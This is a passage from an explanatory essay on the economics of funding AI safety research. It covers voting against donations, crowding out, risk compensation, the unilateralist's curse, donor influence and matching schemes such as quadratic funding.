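For the person who puts the risk at 10%, this means giving until *X* = 0.18*c*. If each income is 1, the tax has already provided 0.0624 for research and left this person with 0.9911. The gift, *g*, is then:

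0.0624 + *g* = 0.18 × (0.9911 − *g*)

*g* = 0.098

The most worried person gives 9.8% of their income on top of the tax. Total spending rises to 16.1% of one person's income, which is 56% of the level implied by averaging people's beliefs.

Nobody else gives anything. The person who puts the risk at 5% would give only if total spending were below 9% of what they consume, and it is already well above that. The other five want even less spending. The table compares this result with the alternatives, including one with no tax.

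| | Most worried person pays | Each of the others pays | Total, % of one income | Share of level from averaged beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote only | 0.9% | 0.9% | 6.2% | 22% |
| Vote and gift | 10.7% | 0.9% | 16.1% | 56% |
| Gift only | 15.3% | 0% | 15.3% | 53% |
| Averaged beliefs | 4.1% | 4.1% | 28.7% | 100% |

One gift more than doubles the research and places no burden on people who doubt the danger. But total research is still little more than half the level that averaging people's beliefs would give, and one person pays for most of it.

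The gift also weakens support for the tax. If the other six realise that the most worried person will pay anyway, they can abolish the tax, save 0.9% of their incomes and lose hardly any research. Even the person who puts the risk at 5% would vote to abolish it. Ben faced the same temptation when he expected Cora to buy the first study.

The result also depends heavily on the size of the group. Suppose that the population doubles to 14, with two people holding each view. The same tax rate now raises twice as much money, but the most worried people want no more research for their own protection than before. Each of them gives only 2.5% of income, and the total reaches 30% of the level from averaged beliefs. With 20 people, the tax raises:

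20 × 0.892% = 17.8% of one income

This is already 18% of what the most worried person has left after tax, so they have no selfish reason to give. In any larger population with the same mix of views, no selfish person gives anything.

Even without the tax, selfish donors in a large country would give very little in total. However many of them put the risk at 10%, they would all stop giving once total spending reached 18% of one person's annual consumption. At the American average of $56,000, that is about $10,000 for the whole country.

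In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (1988), the economist James Andreoni proved a similar result for charity in general. He modeled people who care about the total supply of a public good but not about who pays for it, and showed that the fraction who contribute shrinks to zero as the economy grows. Since ordinary people do give to large charities, he concluded that the model leaves out something important about why they give.

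Concern for other people is one thing it could leave out. Suppose that the person who puts the risk at 10% lives in a country of millions and counts a stranger's life as worth some fraction of their own. They will add to what the tax provides only if this fraction is above 5%, which is the median voter's belief divided by theirs:

0.5% ÷ 10% = 5%

Someone who puts the risk at 1% would donate only if they valued a stranger's life at more than half their own. The median voter gives nothing even if they value everyone equally, because the vote has already set public funding at the amount they think best for the whole country.

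If one person in seven puts the risk at 10%, and each of them values a stranger's life at a tenth of their own, they each give about 5.5% of their income. Total donations then reach 41% of the funding level calculated from averaged beliefs. So donors in a large country could pay for a good deal of research, but only if the people who worry most about the risk also care a fair amount about strangers.

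### Crowding out

Crowding out is the fall in private giving caused by a rise in public spending on the same thing. In the table above, the tax raises 6.2% of one income for research, but total funding is only 0.8 points higher than when the most worried person pays alone. That person's gift falls by the other 5.4 points, so about 87% of the public money replaces private giving.

The theory behind this comes from the economist Peter Warr and from *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986). Suppose the government takes $1,000 from the most worried person and spends it on safety research. If that person cuts their gift by $1,000, the research gets as much as before and they have as much left to consume. They had already chosen this combination over every other they could afford, so they choose it again, and the tax has no effect.

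The result is different when the government taxes people who give nothing, because they have no gift to reduce. But the most worried person then gets more research without paying for it, so they give less and consume more. In the example, each dollar taxed from the other six raises total spending by about 15 cents.

The same reasoning applies to moving money between donors. In the population of 14, the two most worried people each give 2.5% of their income. If the government moves 1% of an income from one to the other, the first gives 1.5%, the second gives 3.5%, and the total stays the same. This holds only while both keep giving. If the government moves 3%, the first person can't cut a 2.5% gift by that much, so they stop giving. The second raises their gift to 5.0%, and total spending rises very slightly. Bergstrom and colleagues showed in general that larger redistributions can change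 the supply of a public good by changing who contributes.

Some of their other results surprised economists at the time, according to *Guest editor's introduction* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007). For example, making incomes more equal can reduce the supply of a privately funded public good. If all the donors have the same preferences, they end up consuming the same amount, whatever their incomes. A nurse and a millionaire who gave to the same cause and had the same preferences would therefore live equally well, because the millionaire would give away the whole difference in income.

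Nobody expects to see this. *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (Bernheim 1986) calls such implications untenable and traces them to the assumption that people care about their own gifts only because of what the gifts add to the total.

Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, argued that donors may care about the total funding a cause receives, but may also give because of social pressure, guilt, sympathy or the "warm glow" of having given. Paying tax provides little warm glow, even when the money goes to the same laboratory, so a donor who loses $1,000 in tax will usually cut their gift by less than $1,000. Andreoni concluded that government funding will only partly crowd out private gifts, and that moving money from less altruistic to more altruistic people will raise total funding.

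Complete crowding out can also fail for a less psychological reason. In Barbieri and Malueg's model, people have some private information, so each donor has to guess what the others will give. A dollar of public money can then reduce donations by less than a dollar, exactly a dollar or more than a dollar.

Estimates of how much government funding displaces private giving vary widely with the method. *Government Support and Charitable Donations* (de Wit and Bekkers, 2017) combined the results of earlier studies. In experiments, an extra dollar from the government reduced private giving by 64 cents on average, while outside the laboratory it was associated with a 6-cent increase. People in an experiment can see exactly what the government has contributed, but most real donors don't know. Governments and donors may also both be drawn to popular causes, which would hide some of the displacement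 in real-world data.

Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, found a much larger effect in data on more than 8,000 American charities. Private donations fell by about 75 cents for every dollar of government grants. This was mostly because the charities that received grants cut back on fundraising, not because donors reacted to the grants. If this is also true of institutes that do AI safety research, a government could avoid much of the loss by giving grants on condition that the institutes keep raising money.

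Crowding out should also be weaker when public and private money pay for different things. Weisbrod expected one sector's spending to displace another's completely only if both supplied the same pure public good. If the government pays to test whether AI models can help people make pathogens, a donor who cares about interpretability has little reason to stop funding an interpretability group, because the test is a poor substitute for the group's work.

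### Do more diverse places have larger nonprofit sectors?

Weisbrod's theory holds only if nonprofits supply the same kinds of goods as governments, and his evidence for this is fairly good. He compared American hospitals, where nonprofits accounted for 73% of spending, governments for 22% and for-profit companies for 5%. An emergency department is partly a public good, because people benefit from having one nearby even if they never use it. Among hospitals with fewer than 50 beds in 1969, 80.3% of government hospitals and 78.5% of nonprofit hospitals had one, compared with 58.7% of for-profit hospitals. Cancer research programmes and social work departments were also less common in for-profit hospitals of similar size.

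The evidence on disagreement is weaker. Weisbrod used 24 observations of the United States between 1929 and 1969 to test whether non-defence government spending was a smaller share of the economy when the population was more varied. He measured variety in income, age, education, religion, race and how urban people's surroundings were. For five of the six, more variety went with a smaller government, as he had predicted. But only religion and race were statistically significant, and he used 13 explanatory variables on 24 observations. The Depression and the growth of federal programmes also fall within those 40 years, so it would be easy to mistake some other change for an effect of diversity.

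Most later research tests more directly whether diverse places have larger nonprofit sectors, comparing cities, states or countries by the number of organisations, their money or their staff. Thirty-seven studies published by the end of 2016 contain 491 estimates of the relationship, of which 265 are positive, 194 are negative and 32 are zero. The average correlation of 0.034 is statistically significant and positive, as Weisbrod predicted, but it accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation in sector size between places.

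The result also depends on the kind of diversity. Places with more variety in age, education, ethnicity, language or religion tend to have slightly larger nonprofit sectors, but places with more variety in income do not. This fits the theory poorly, because income should affect what people are willing to pay for public goods more directly than most of the other traits.

The relationship may be weak partly because diversity has opposing effects. It leaves more people dissatisfied with what the government provides, but people in mixed communities also tend to trust each other less and give less to shared causes.

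Comparisons between countries conflict as well. Across the 22 countries in the Johns Hopkins Comparative Nonprofit Sector Project's data, religious diversity has no relationship to the size of the nonprofit sector, but countries whose governments give nonprofits more support have larger sectors. This suggests that governments and nonprofits work together, and doesn't fit the idea that nonprofits fill gaps the government leaves.

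When the health and education sectors are analysed separately, with controls for income and political freedom, countries with higher government spending do have fewer paid nonprofit jobs, as Weisbrod's theory predicts. This relationship disappears when volunteers are counted as well as paid staff, and religious diversity still makes no detectable difference. With only 22 countries, neither analysis is conclusive.

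Paarlberg and Zuhlke (2019), in *Revisiting the Theory of Government Failure in the Face of Heterogeneous Demands*, tested a more refined version of the theory. If disagreement works as Weisbrod described, diversity should first reduce government funding, and that reduction should then lead to a larger nonprofit sector. They instead found that more diversity generally went with larger government, and larger government went with a larger nonprofit sector, though the results depended on the type of good.

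None of this research measures disagreement about the public good being funded. A town's mix of religions and incomes may not reflect how much its residents disagree about AI. So the small correlations don't refute the claim that people who worry about AI will pay for more research than the majority wants, but they do make it unsafe to assume that donors will reliably fill whatever funding gap a vote leaves.

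### Salamon's four failures, and some replies

Weisbrod explains charity as a response to the failures of markets and governments. Lester Salamon, an American scholar of nonprofits, added that voluntary organisations also fail in their own ways, and Salamon and Toepler describe four of these failures.

"Philanthropic insufficiency" means that gifts are too small and unreliable for the problem, and often most plentiful where people need them least. In the seven-person example, the gift and the tax together reach only 56% of the level based on averaged beliefs. Salamon and Toepler's remedy is taxation, and they quote an early American writer on charity who described the law as a way of "bringing up the laggards". A defender of donors can reply that the vote alone reaches 22%, and that the right comparison is with what governments actually spend, not what they ideally would. This is a good reply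 to anyone who wants to prevent donors from giving, but it isn't a reason to prefer donors to taxpayers, because reaching 56% requires both.

"Philanthropic particularism" is the tendency of donors to favour some groups or places and neglect others. A charity might feed the poor of one parish while people in the next go hungry. This matters less for AI safety research, since a donor who wants to protect only Californians cannot easily limit the protection to California. But donors can still neglect some subjects. If most of them fear extinction, they may pay for work on controlling very advanced systems and leave little for harms that mainly affect people they never meet, such as fraud against the elderly. Having many donors with different worries reduces this problem, except for subjects that interest none of them.

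Salamon and Toepler use "philanthropic paternalism" to describe welfare that poor people receive as a gift from the rich rather than as a right. Nobody applies to a safety laboratory for personal help, so the closest equivalent is donors' control over which research takes place. Whether donors have the standing to decide this is a separate question from whether they decide well. Independence is an advantage in deciding well, because a donor can support an approach that most experts think hopeless without first persuading a majority, and a few of those approaches may turn out to be right.

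"Philanthropic amateurism" is a lack of professional skill. Volunteers may be bad at treating mental illness or running a hospital, while governments can set standards and pay for trained staff. Donors to AI safety research can avoid most of this problem by hiring experts, but they still have to choose between experts, and a donor who knows little about machine learning can be misled by a confident applicant. A government agency would have an advantage here only if it had its own technical staff.

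Independent funders can also be hard to coordinate. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American charities mobilised people quickly, but many then resisted efforts to coordinate them with each other or with the government because they feared losing their independence. Two donors could likewise pay for the same safety study while a better one went unfunded. Such duplication does less harm in research than in disaster relief, since a second group that repeats an experiment at least checks the result.

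Salamon and Toepler conclude that governments and voluntary organisations should work together because each is strong where the other is weak. Some economists of the Austrian school, which emphasises how little central planners can know, reject the idea of voluntary failure and argue that nonprofits do better without government money. Their concern is reasonable when a grant comes with conditions that remove the flexibility donors valued. But independence from government doesn't solve free-riding, which in a large population is the main obstacle to funding safety research with gifts.

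### Why people give to some causes

Weisbrod noticed that charities put pressure on people to give, even though they cannot imprison those who refuse. Neighbours ask for money in person, colleagues can see who has contributed, and a generous donor may get their name on a hospital wing. One charity offered a road atlas in return for three dollars. Weisbrod thought such pressure differed from taxation in degree.

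These rewards are stronger for some causes than for others. A person who gives to a children's hospital can expect almost everyone they know to approve. Someone deciding whether to give to AI safety research may have friends who think the danger is science fiction, so they would get less admiration for giving and feel less embarrassed about not giving. Disagreement about the risk therefore weakens one of the pressures that make people donate, even though it leaves more for donors to do. But if most of someone's friends put the risk at 10%, they may feel strong pressure to give, even if the rest of the country would think them eccentric.

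Relief for the poor also appeals to donors because they can imagine the person they are helping and often learn how the money was used. If a safety study prevents a catastrophe, nobody can identify the people it saved. Donors may therefore get less satisfaction from funding safety research, although some care more about how many people they help than about being able to picture them.

### The comparison with medical research

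Medical research is the charitable cause most like AI safety research. Both produce knowledge that anyone can use, both need specialists, and in both fields most projects achieve less than researchers hoped. In medicine, a large charity, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), and a large government agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), fund similar work. HHMI's money comes from its endowment, and the NIH's comes from taxpayers.

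The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have traditionally funded scientists on different terms. HHMI appoints scientists for several years, lets them change direction, and is fairly forgiving at the first review if their early work fails. A standard NIH grant funds a specified project for a shorter period, and a scientist whose project fails may find it hard to get another grant.

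Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared HHMI scientists with others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied mainly on the NIH. They weighted the comparison group to resemble the HHMI scientists before their appointment. The HHMI appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by about 39%, and their output of papers in the most cited 1% by about 96%. The HHMI scientists also produced about 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than any they had published before the appointment. Having both more great successes and more failures suggests that they were taking bigger scientific risks. The subjects of their papers also changed more.

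The comparison has limits. HHMI chooses people it expects to do exceptional work, and it may notice promise that doesn't appear in their publication records. It also gives them money and prestige, not just freedom, so the results don't isolate the effect of its tolerance of failure. A government agency could offer the same terms, so the findings are a reason for any funder to support people for longer and forgive failed projects.

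Donors may still find it easier than governments do to fund projects that might fail. A politician can embarrass an agency by reading out the title of a failed project, and the agency may respond by choosing projects that are more likely to succeed. An endowed charity has no voters to answer to. This could matter for AI safety research, where a funder who insisted on predictable results would probably get small improvements to today's models.

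But this argument is about uncertain science, not about how much danger the public should accept. If HHMI pays for ten unusual ideas about cancer and nine fail, it loses money and some scientists lose time. If a developer releases a dangerous model, people who never agreed to the risk may die. Both are called "risk", but we can infer little about a person's attitude to one from their attitude to the other.

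A donor who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and thinks even 0.1% unacceptable could sensibly pay for a study with a 95% chance of failing. The study costs a known amount, and if it works it could reduce a danger the donor finds unacceptable. Someone else might worry little about advanced AI and still refuse to pay for any research without a clear plan and a likely result. The evidence from medicine is relevant to how a funder should choose projects and treat scientists. It can't settle how much safety research the seven people should fund, because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and a charity's skill at finding good scientists doesn't resolve that disagreement.

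## Research that some of the public does not want

The case for donors assumes that extra research harms nobody, but a study can harm Ana even if she pays nothing for it. Suppose she has an illness that AI might help cure, the third study would delay the treatment by a few months, and she would pay $40 to avoid the delay. The study's value to her then falls from $5 to −$35, and its value to the group falls from $95 to $55, which is below its $90 price. If a donor buys it anyway, Ana is worse off without having had a vote on it.

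Safety research can hurt people who never asked for it. It can delay AI, make AI more capable, or make developers feel safe enough to take more chances.

### Safety research that advances capability

A researcher can raise a model's score on a safety test by fixing the specific fault or by making the model better at everything. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that the second method can bring dangerous AI closer, even if the researcher meant well.

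Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how closely safety tests track general ability. They combined the results of 12 ability tests into one capability score for each of about two dozen chat models, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on various safety tests. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which rates how well a chatbot's answers suit human preferences, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. The ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so MT-Bench looks much like another ability test.

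This shows that more capable models do better on some safety tests, not that safety research made them more capable. Ren and colleagues cite methods that made models harder to attack without improving their general abilities. But training on human feedback, the largest category of safety papers that three leading developers published up to mid-2024, is the kind of work that raises scores on such preference tests.

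Safety donors have also helped capability research through their personal connections. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, the lead donor to an organisation Yudkowsky had founded, which was one of the first to study extinction risk from AI. Thiel became the first investor in DeepMind, which set out to build AI with general intelligence.

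Nobody knows how large these spillovers are. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) points out that foundations, governments and companies fund alignment research without measuring how much each project adds to capability. In *Expert Survey* (2025), one respondent worried that research on forecasting AI capabilities could help developers enough to cancel its safety benefits.

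When safety research also makes AI more capable, the people who worry most about AI have the most reason to object, while those who want AI sooner may welcome it. Donors could ask researchers to report effects on capability alongside safety results, as *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* proposes, but this would reveal only the effects that researchers can measure.

### When safer methods lead to more danger

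When something becomes safer, people may use it more dangerously. Economists call this risk compensation. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving less carefully.

*Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the idea to an AI developer. A version of its model with simple numbers shows how safety research can leave the danger unchanged. Let "speed" stand for how capable the developer's AI is and how quickly and widely it deploys it, and "safety" for the state of safety research. Suppose that:

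chance of catastrophe = speed² ÷ safety

If all goes well, the developer gains an amount equal to its speed. If not, it gets nothing. It therefore chooses the speed that maximises:

(1 − speed² ÷ safety) × speed

The best speed is the square root of a third of the safety level.

| Safety | Speed | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 (best choice) | 33% | 0.67 |
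| 12 | 1 | 8% | 0.92 |
| 12 | 2 (best choice) | 33% | 1.33 |
| 12 | 3 | 75% | 0.75 |

Quadrupling safety would cut the danger from 33% to 8% if the developer kept its old speed. But the developer does better by doubling its speed, which brings the danger back to 33%. The research then benefits people who want AI quickly, and a donor who only wanted less danger has funded faster deployment.

Safety research can even increase the danger. In the table, the developer thinks a world without AI would be as bad as a catastrophe. If it instead values that world at 1, it maximises (1 − speed² ÷ safety) × (speed + 1). When the safety level rises from 5 to 16, the developer increases its speed from 1 to 2, and the danger rises from 20% to 25%. A developer with something to lose is careful while the technology is very dangerous, but safer methods give it less reason to be careful. Similarly, if aeroplanes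 still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer people would die in crashes.

The result changes if something other than fear of an accident limits the developer's speed. If the developer has only enough chips for a speed of 1, raising safety from 3 to 12 cuts the danger to 8%. Airlines are in roughly this position today. They would gain little by flying more recklessly, and further safety work has made each flight much less likely to crash.

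So the effect of safety research depends heavily on whether safety concerns are holding AI developers back. The post's author guessed that these concerns were not yet restraining developers much, but thought this could easily change as systems became more powerful and dangerous. One reader replied that developers might never hold back, in which case safety research would have its full effect.

Competition can make risk compensation worse, because a developer that uses a safety advance to move faster may also overtake its rivals. In the model behind Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, small safety advances can leave the danger unchanged, while large ones reduce it once companies reach a level of performance that is too costly to exceed. Modeling Cooperation thinks a safety advance is highly unlikely to raise the total danger in practice, because that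 would require quite restrictive assumptions. The forum post takes that possibility more seriously.

There is little direct evidence on whether AI safety research leads people to take more risks. In other fields, safety measures usually reduce accidents even if people respond by taking more risks, but that response can take years, so early results may look too good. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which introduced a way to read and steer a model's internal activity, acknowledges that such work could make people less worried about deceptive AI and encourage developers to race, though this is a guess.

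*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gave people a choice between safe and unsafe development at different levels of risk. As the title suggests, people were more likely to choose unsafe development when they fell behind. If real developers also take risks mainly because they are behind, a safer method might change their speed less than the simple model implies.

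The effect of safety research on deployment also depends on the kind of research. A developer may be more willing to deploy a model that it can control better, but may decide to wait if a test reveals an unexpected danger.

### Research that supports delay

A test that reveals a danger is of little use if the developer releases the model anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that much safety research therefore depends on "capability restraint", the ability to stop or slow AI development when the results are bad.

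People who want AI's benefits soon have a real objection to this. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the 18-month scenario described earlier to three competing companies.

| | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race, 5% of computing power for safety | 18 months | 75% |
| Companies race, 25% for safety | Not reported | 53.6% |
| Common limit on capability research | 69 months | 4.1% |

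Most of the protection comes from waiting more than four years longer. The 75% is an assumption, so the comparison is more informative than the percentages. Gan also chooses the common limit that is best for the companies as a group, without counting what their customers lose by waiting.

Someone who believed the 75% estimate would probably accept the delay, even if they hoped for a cure. But someone who put the danger at 0.01% would see the delay as causing four years of avoidable deaths, and might reasonably object to research used mainly to justify such a limit, even if donors paid for all of it.

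But the research causes a delay only if a developer or a legislature acts on it, and so far governments have asked for much less. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, audits could lower the danger but would not slow the race.

### The most optimistic of five funders

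In 1859 Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, where there were almost none in the wild. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm. Many other people could have imported rabbits, but one person who misjudged the danger was enough to introduce them.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to illustrate a problem that arises even when everyone means well. If any member of a group can act alone, the group will act whenever its most optimistic member thinks it should. A larger group is more likely to include someone who is badly mistaken.

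Suppose five foundations are each considering whether to pay for the publication of a detailed guide to the weak points in AI models' safeguards. The guide would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1 to the public. Each foundation estimates this value independently, and its errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A foundation will fund the guide if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five does so is:

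1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 58%

With ten foundations, the chance would be 82%. If the five agreed to follow a majority vote, at least three would have to make the same mistake, so the chance would fall to about 3%.

By the same arithmetic, having several independent funders helps when a project is good. If the guide had a true value of +1, a single foundation would wrongly reject it 16% of the time, but all five would reject it only about once in 10,000. Having several funders is therefore an advantage when the worst outcome is a wasted grant, but a danger when a single grant can cause serious harm.

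Real donors' errors aren't independent. Campos and Schiff report the criticism that AI safety is close to a "monoculture", with shared ideas and assumptions that came from a small community. If all five foundations always made the same mistake, the chance of funding the harmful guide would fall back to 16%. But five foundations would then be no better than one at noticing a good project, which weakens the main argument for having several. And if they all leaned towards publishing, each could be more likely to fund the guide.

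Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should be less willing to do so. These people could share their evidence, hold a vote, or follow an existing law or custom. If they can't communicate, each can ask whether most of the others would approve. Even letting the tallest person decide, though arbitrary, would remove the bias towards action because only one person's errors would count.

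*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that, historically, people who acted alone have mostly done good. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues admit that the record doesn't clearly favour conformity, but suggest that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures. They also think independence may have been more valuable when scholars deferred too much to authority. Neither point shows how often a modern funder who ignores other funders turns out to be right.

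### Free drivers and solar geoengineering

People can also disagree about how much of something to do, and the person who wants the most may get their way. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, calls this person the "free driver". Unlike a free rider, a free driver does something cheap enough to fund alone, and everyone has to live with the result.

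Weitzman's example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 did this naturally and lowered average temperatures by about 0.5°C for a year or two. He cites a rough estimate of $8 billion a year for offsetting this century's expected warming, which many countries could afford alone. But the particles could also change rainfall and damage the ozone layer.

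Suppose seven countries with equal populations want to cool the planet by 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2°C. If each can act alone and nobody can reverse the cooling, the planet cools by 1.2°C, which is more than six of the seven want. A majority vote would give 0.3°C.

Weitzman thinks that too much cooling may be worse than too little, and suggests, somewhat arbitrarily, treating it as three times as bad. In his model, the best rule then requires three-quarters of the votes to increase cooling and only a quarter to decrease it. Six of the seven countries would approve the first 0.1°C. Only five would approve 0.2°C, which is less than three-quarters, so cooling stops at 0.1°C. Weitzman assumes that every country weighs the two kinds of error the same way. He calls his proposal naive because countries rarely accept binding votes.

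Most safety research is too expensive for free driving to be the main problem, as the earlier examples of underfunding showed. Free driving is a greater concern with the publication of dangerous methods, because publishing can cost almost nothing and nobody can undo it.

Scientists have so far done little more than study solar geoengineering, but even small experiments have met resistance, whoever paid for them:

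| Project | Money | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SPICE, Britain | State | Planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon. The scientists cancelled the test in 2012, citing a lack of rules and a patent application that raised a conflict of interest. |
| SCoPEx, Harvard | Donors | Planned a balloon test in Sweden without releasing particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected, and the project's advisers recommended a halt in 2021. Harvard ended the project in 2024. |
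| Make Sunsets, United States | Commercial | Released sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico and sold "cooling credits". In 2023 Mexico's government said it would ban such experiments. |

These tests posed little physical danger, but the Saami Council objected that nobody had consulted the people who lived there and that the research could lead to a technology too dangerous to use. SPICE raised similar doubts even though it was publicly funded. In 2025, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency nevertheless began a programme of about £57 million that includes small outdoor experiments and requires researchers to consult local people first.

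These cases suggest that people care about who controls the technology and whether anyone asked them, as well as who pays. They also show a drawback of letting objectors stop research early. The Swedish flight would have tested equipment, and cancelling it left everyone, including the objectors, with less evidence about whether the technology could work safely.

### Donors' power over public questions

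Some critics object to rich donors deciding public questions even when nobody suffers a measurable harm. In *Just Giving* (2018), the political theorist Rob Reich points out that voters can't remove a foundation's directors and customers can't take their business elsewhere, even though the public helps pay for the foundation's work through tax relief. Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that large gifts can be paternalistic and can give donors unequal power over other citizens, even when the donors mean well. Theodore Lechterman argues in *The Tyranny of Generosity* that citizens should settle some matters together, so a donor who settles them alone takes that choice away from everyone else, even if the donor chooses well.

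AI safety seems more open to this criticism than most causes. Campos and Schiff describe the movement to reduce extreme AI risks as led by an elite with close ties to major donors, unlike the mass movements for animal welfare or the climate. These donors can influence which dangers researchers study and which experts politicians hear from.

Reich also defends foundations on the grounds that they can fund long, uncertain experiments that companies and elected governments avoid, and a democratic government can then adopt the ones that work. Several independent foundations can also sustain a minority's ideas and find mistakes that a single agency would miss. This defence holds for AI safety only if the donors disagree with each other.

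Political spending is harder to defend than research grants, because it is meant to change what governments do. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour. By 2026 political groups on both sides were spending heavily. In the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, Public First supported Alex Bores, who favoured AI safety rules, and Leading the Future tried to defeat him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had been the favourite from the start.

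Leicht argues in *The Flood* that this kind of spending mostly provokes spending by the other side and frightens politicians away from the subject. He expects much more of it, because employees of AI companies will become rich when their employers go public. These employees disagree widely. For example, some want to keep the most powerful models inside the laboratories, while others think the only way to make AI safe is to release it gradually in public view.

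Leicht wants many separate organisations to represent these views, so that politicians of every kind could support AI safety in their own terms. He gives the example of a 2026 draft bill that would have strengthened federal safety rules in return for overriding many state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against a sponsor. He thinks someone might have spoken up for the compromise if there had been more independent funders.

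He admits that this may look "undemocratic, technocratic, elitist", but replies that the money is coming regardless. This is a reason to prefer many donors to a few, but it doesn't show that any of them should have such influence. The range of opinions among rich AI employees is also much narrower than among voters. Somebody who can't afford to donate and fears unemployment more than extinction may find that none of the new organisations represents them.

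### When a majority should consent

Consent matters most when a few people's decision could seriously harm many others who can't avoid or reverse the harm. Examples include cooling the whole planet and deploying an AI system with a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act may not be enough. If two of the three people able to carry out a project favour it, but millions of others would suffer from it, there is a good moral case for giving those millions a vote.

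An ordinary interpretability study doesn't need this kind of approval. At worst it will probably waste a donor's money, and someone who merely thinks it pointless isn't harmed by it. Requiring majority approval for every study would also prevent a minority from gathering evidence that might change the majority's mind.

Research that could justify a delay falls between these cases. It seems reasonable to let donors pay for the research and let an elected legislature decide whether to delay. Ana can then vote before she loses anything, though her vote protects her less if the donors can also buy political influence. For dangerous findings, a vote after publication comes too late, so people other than the funder and the researchers need to review the decision about whether to publish.

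Limiting deployment would address risk compensation better than a vote on safety research. The developer in the numerical example doubled its speed without asking anyone, and a vote on the safety research would not have addressed that choice. Companies also carry out capability research without voters' prior approval, so a rule requiring majority consent only for safety research would hold back precautions without restricting the source of the danger.

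## Combining public money with private choice

Taxes can make everyone pay for safety research, but if people vote on the amount, research is funded at the level the median voter prefers. Donations let people act on their own view of the danger, but they raise too little. Some schemes try to combine the two by having the state or a large fund supply much of the money while individuals decide where it goes.

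### Matching gifts and tax relief

Ana, Ben and Cora voted for two studies. Nobody bought the third, because it costs $90 and is worth only $70 to Cora. Weisbrod argued that a majority could rationally pay part of the cost of something it would refuse to pay for in full. In his example of seven people, only three would pay the full tax price for more than the vote provides. But the fourth, the median voter, still benefits a little from an extra unit and will vote to subsidise it if the subsidy is small enough.

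Suppose the state pays 40% of the cost of any further study someone buys. For the third study it pays $36, which costs each person $12 in tax, and Cora pays the other $54. She spends a total of $66 on something worth $70 to her. Ben pays $12 for a benefit of $20, though he would have voted against paying $30 as his share of the full cost. Cora and Ben vote for the subsidy and outvote Ana, who pays $12 for a benefit of $5.

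The state could also stop buying studies itself and offer the 40% subsidy on all of them. Cora would still buy three, because each would cost her $66 and even the third is worth more than that to her.

| | Ana gains | Ben gains | Cora gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two studies paid for by tax | −$20 | $30 | $120 |
| Two paid for by tax, a third subsidised | −$27 | $38 | $124 |
| Three subsidised | $9 | $74 | $52 |

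Subsidising all three moves most of the cost to the person who wants the research most, and even Ana is better off, though she would gain more ($25) if Cora bought one study with no subsidy. This works only because a study is worth most of its price to Cora. In a large country, no one would value a study that highly for their own safety alone, so a 40% subsidy would mainly encourage donors who also care about strangers.

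Tax relief is a subsidy of this kind. A donor who pays 40% tax on the last part of their income and can deduct a $90 gift gives up only $54. The treasury loses $36, which other taxpayers must make up, but the donor alone chooses the project. Deductions therefore give more public money to projects chosen by people with high tax rates. Weisbrod, writing in 1972, also noted that American law let donors deduct either all of a gift or none of it. He thought an efficient subsidy would be larger where more of the benefit went to other people. By that standard, a published interpretability method deserves a larger subsidy than a fix that a company keeps for its own product.

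Matching grants do the same thing more openly. New York City has matched small donations to local election candidates six to one, up to $175. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl argue in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) that such ratios and limits are largely arbitrary, and derive a ratio from the theory of public goods instead.

### Quadratic funding

Under their rule, now usually called quadratic funding, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts:

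funding = (√gift 1 + √gift 2 + …)²

If one person gives $9, the project gets (√9)² = $9. If nine people give $1 each, it gets (9 × √1)² = $81, of which $72 is a subsidy.

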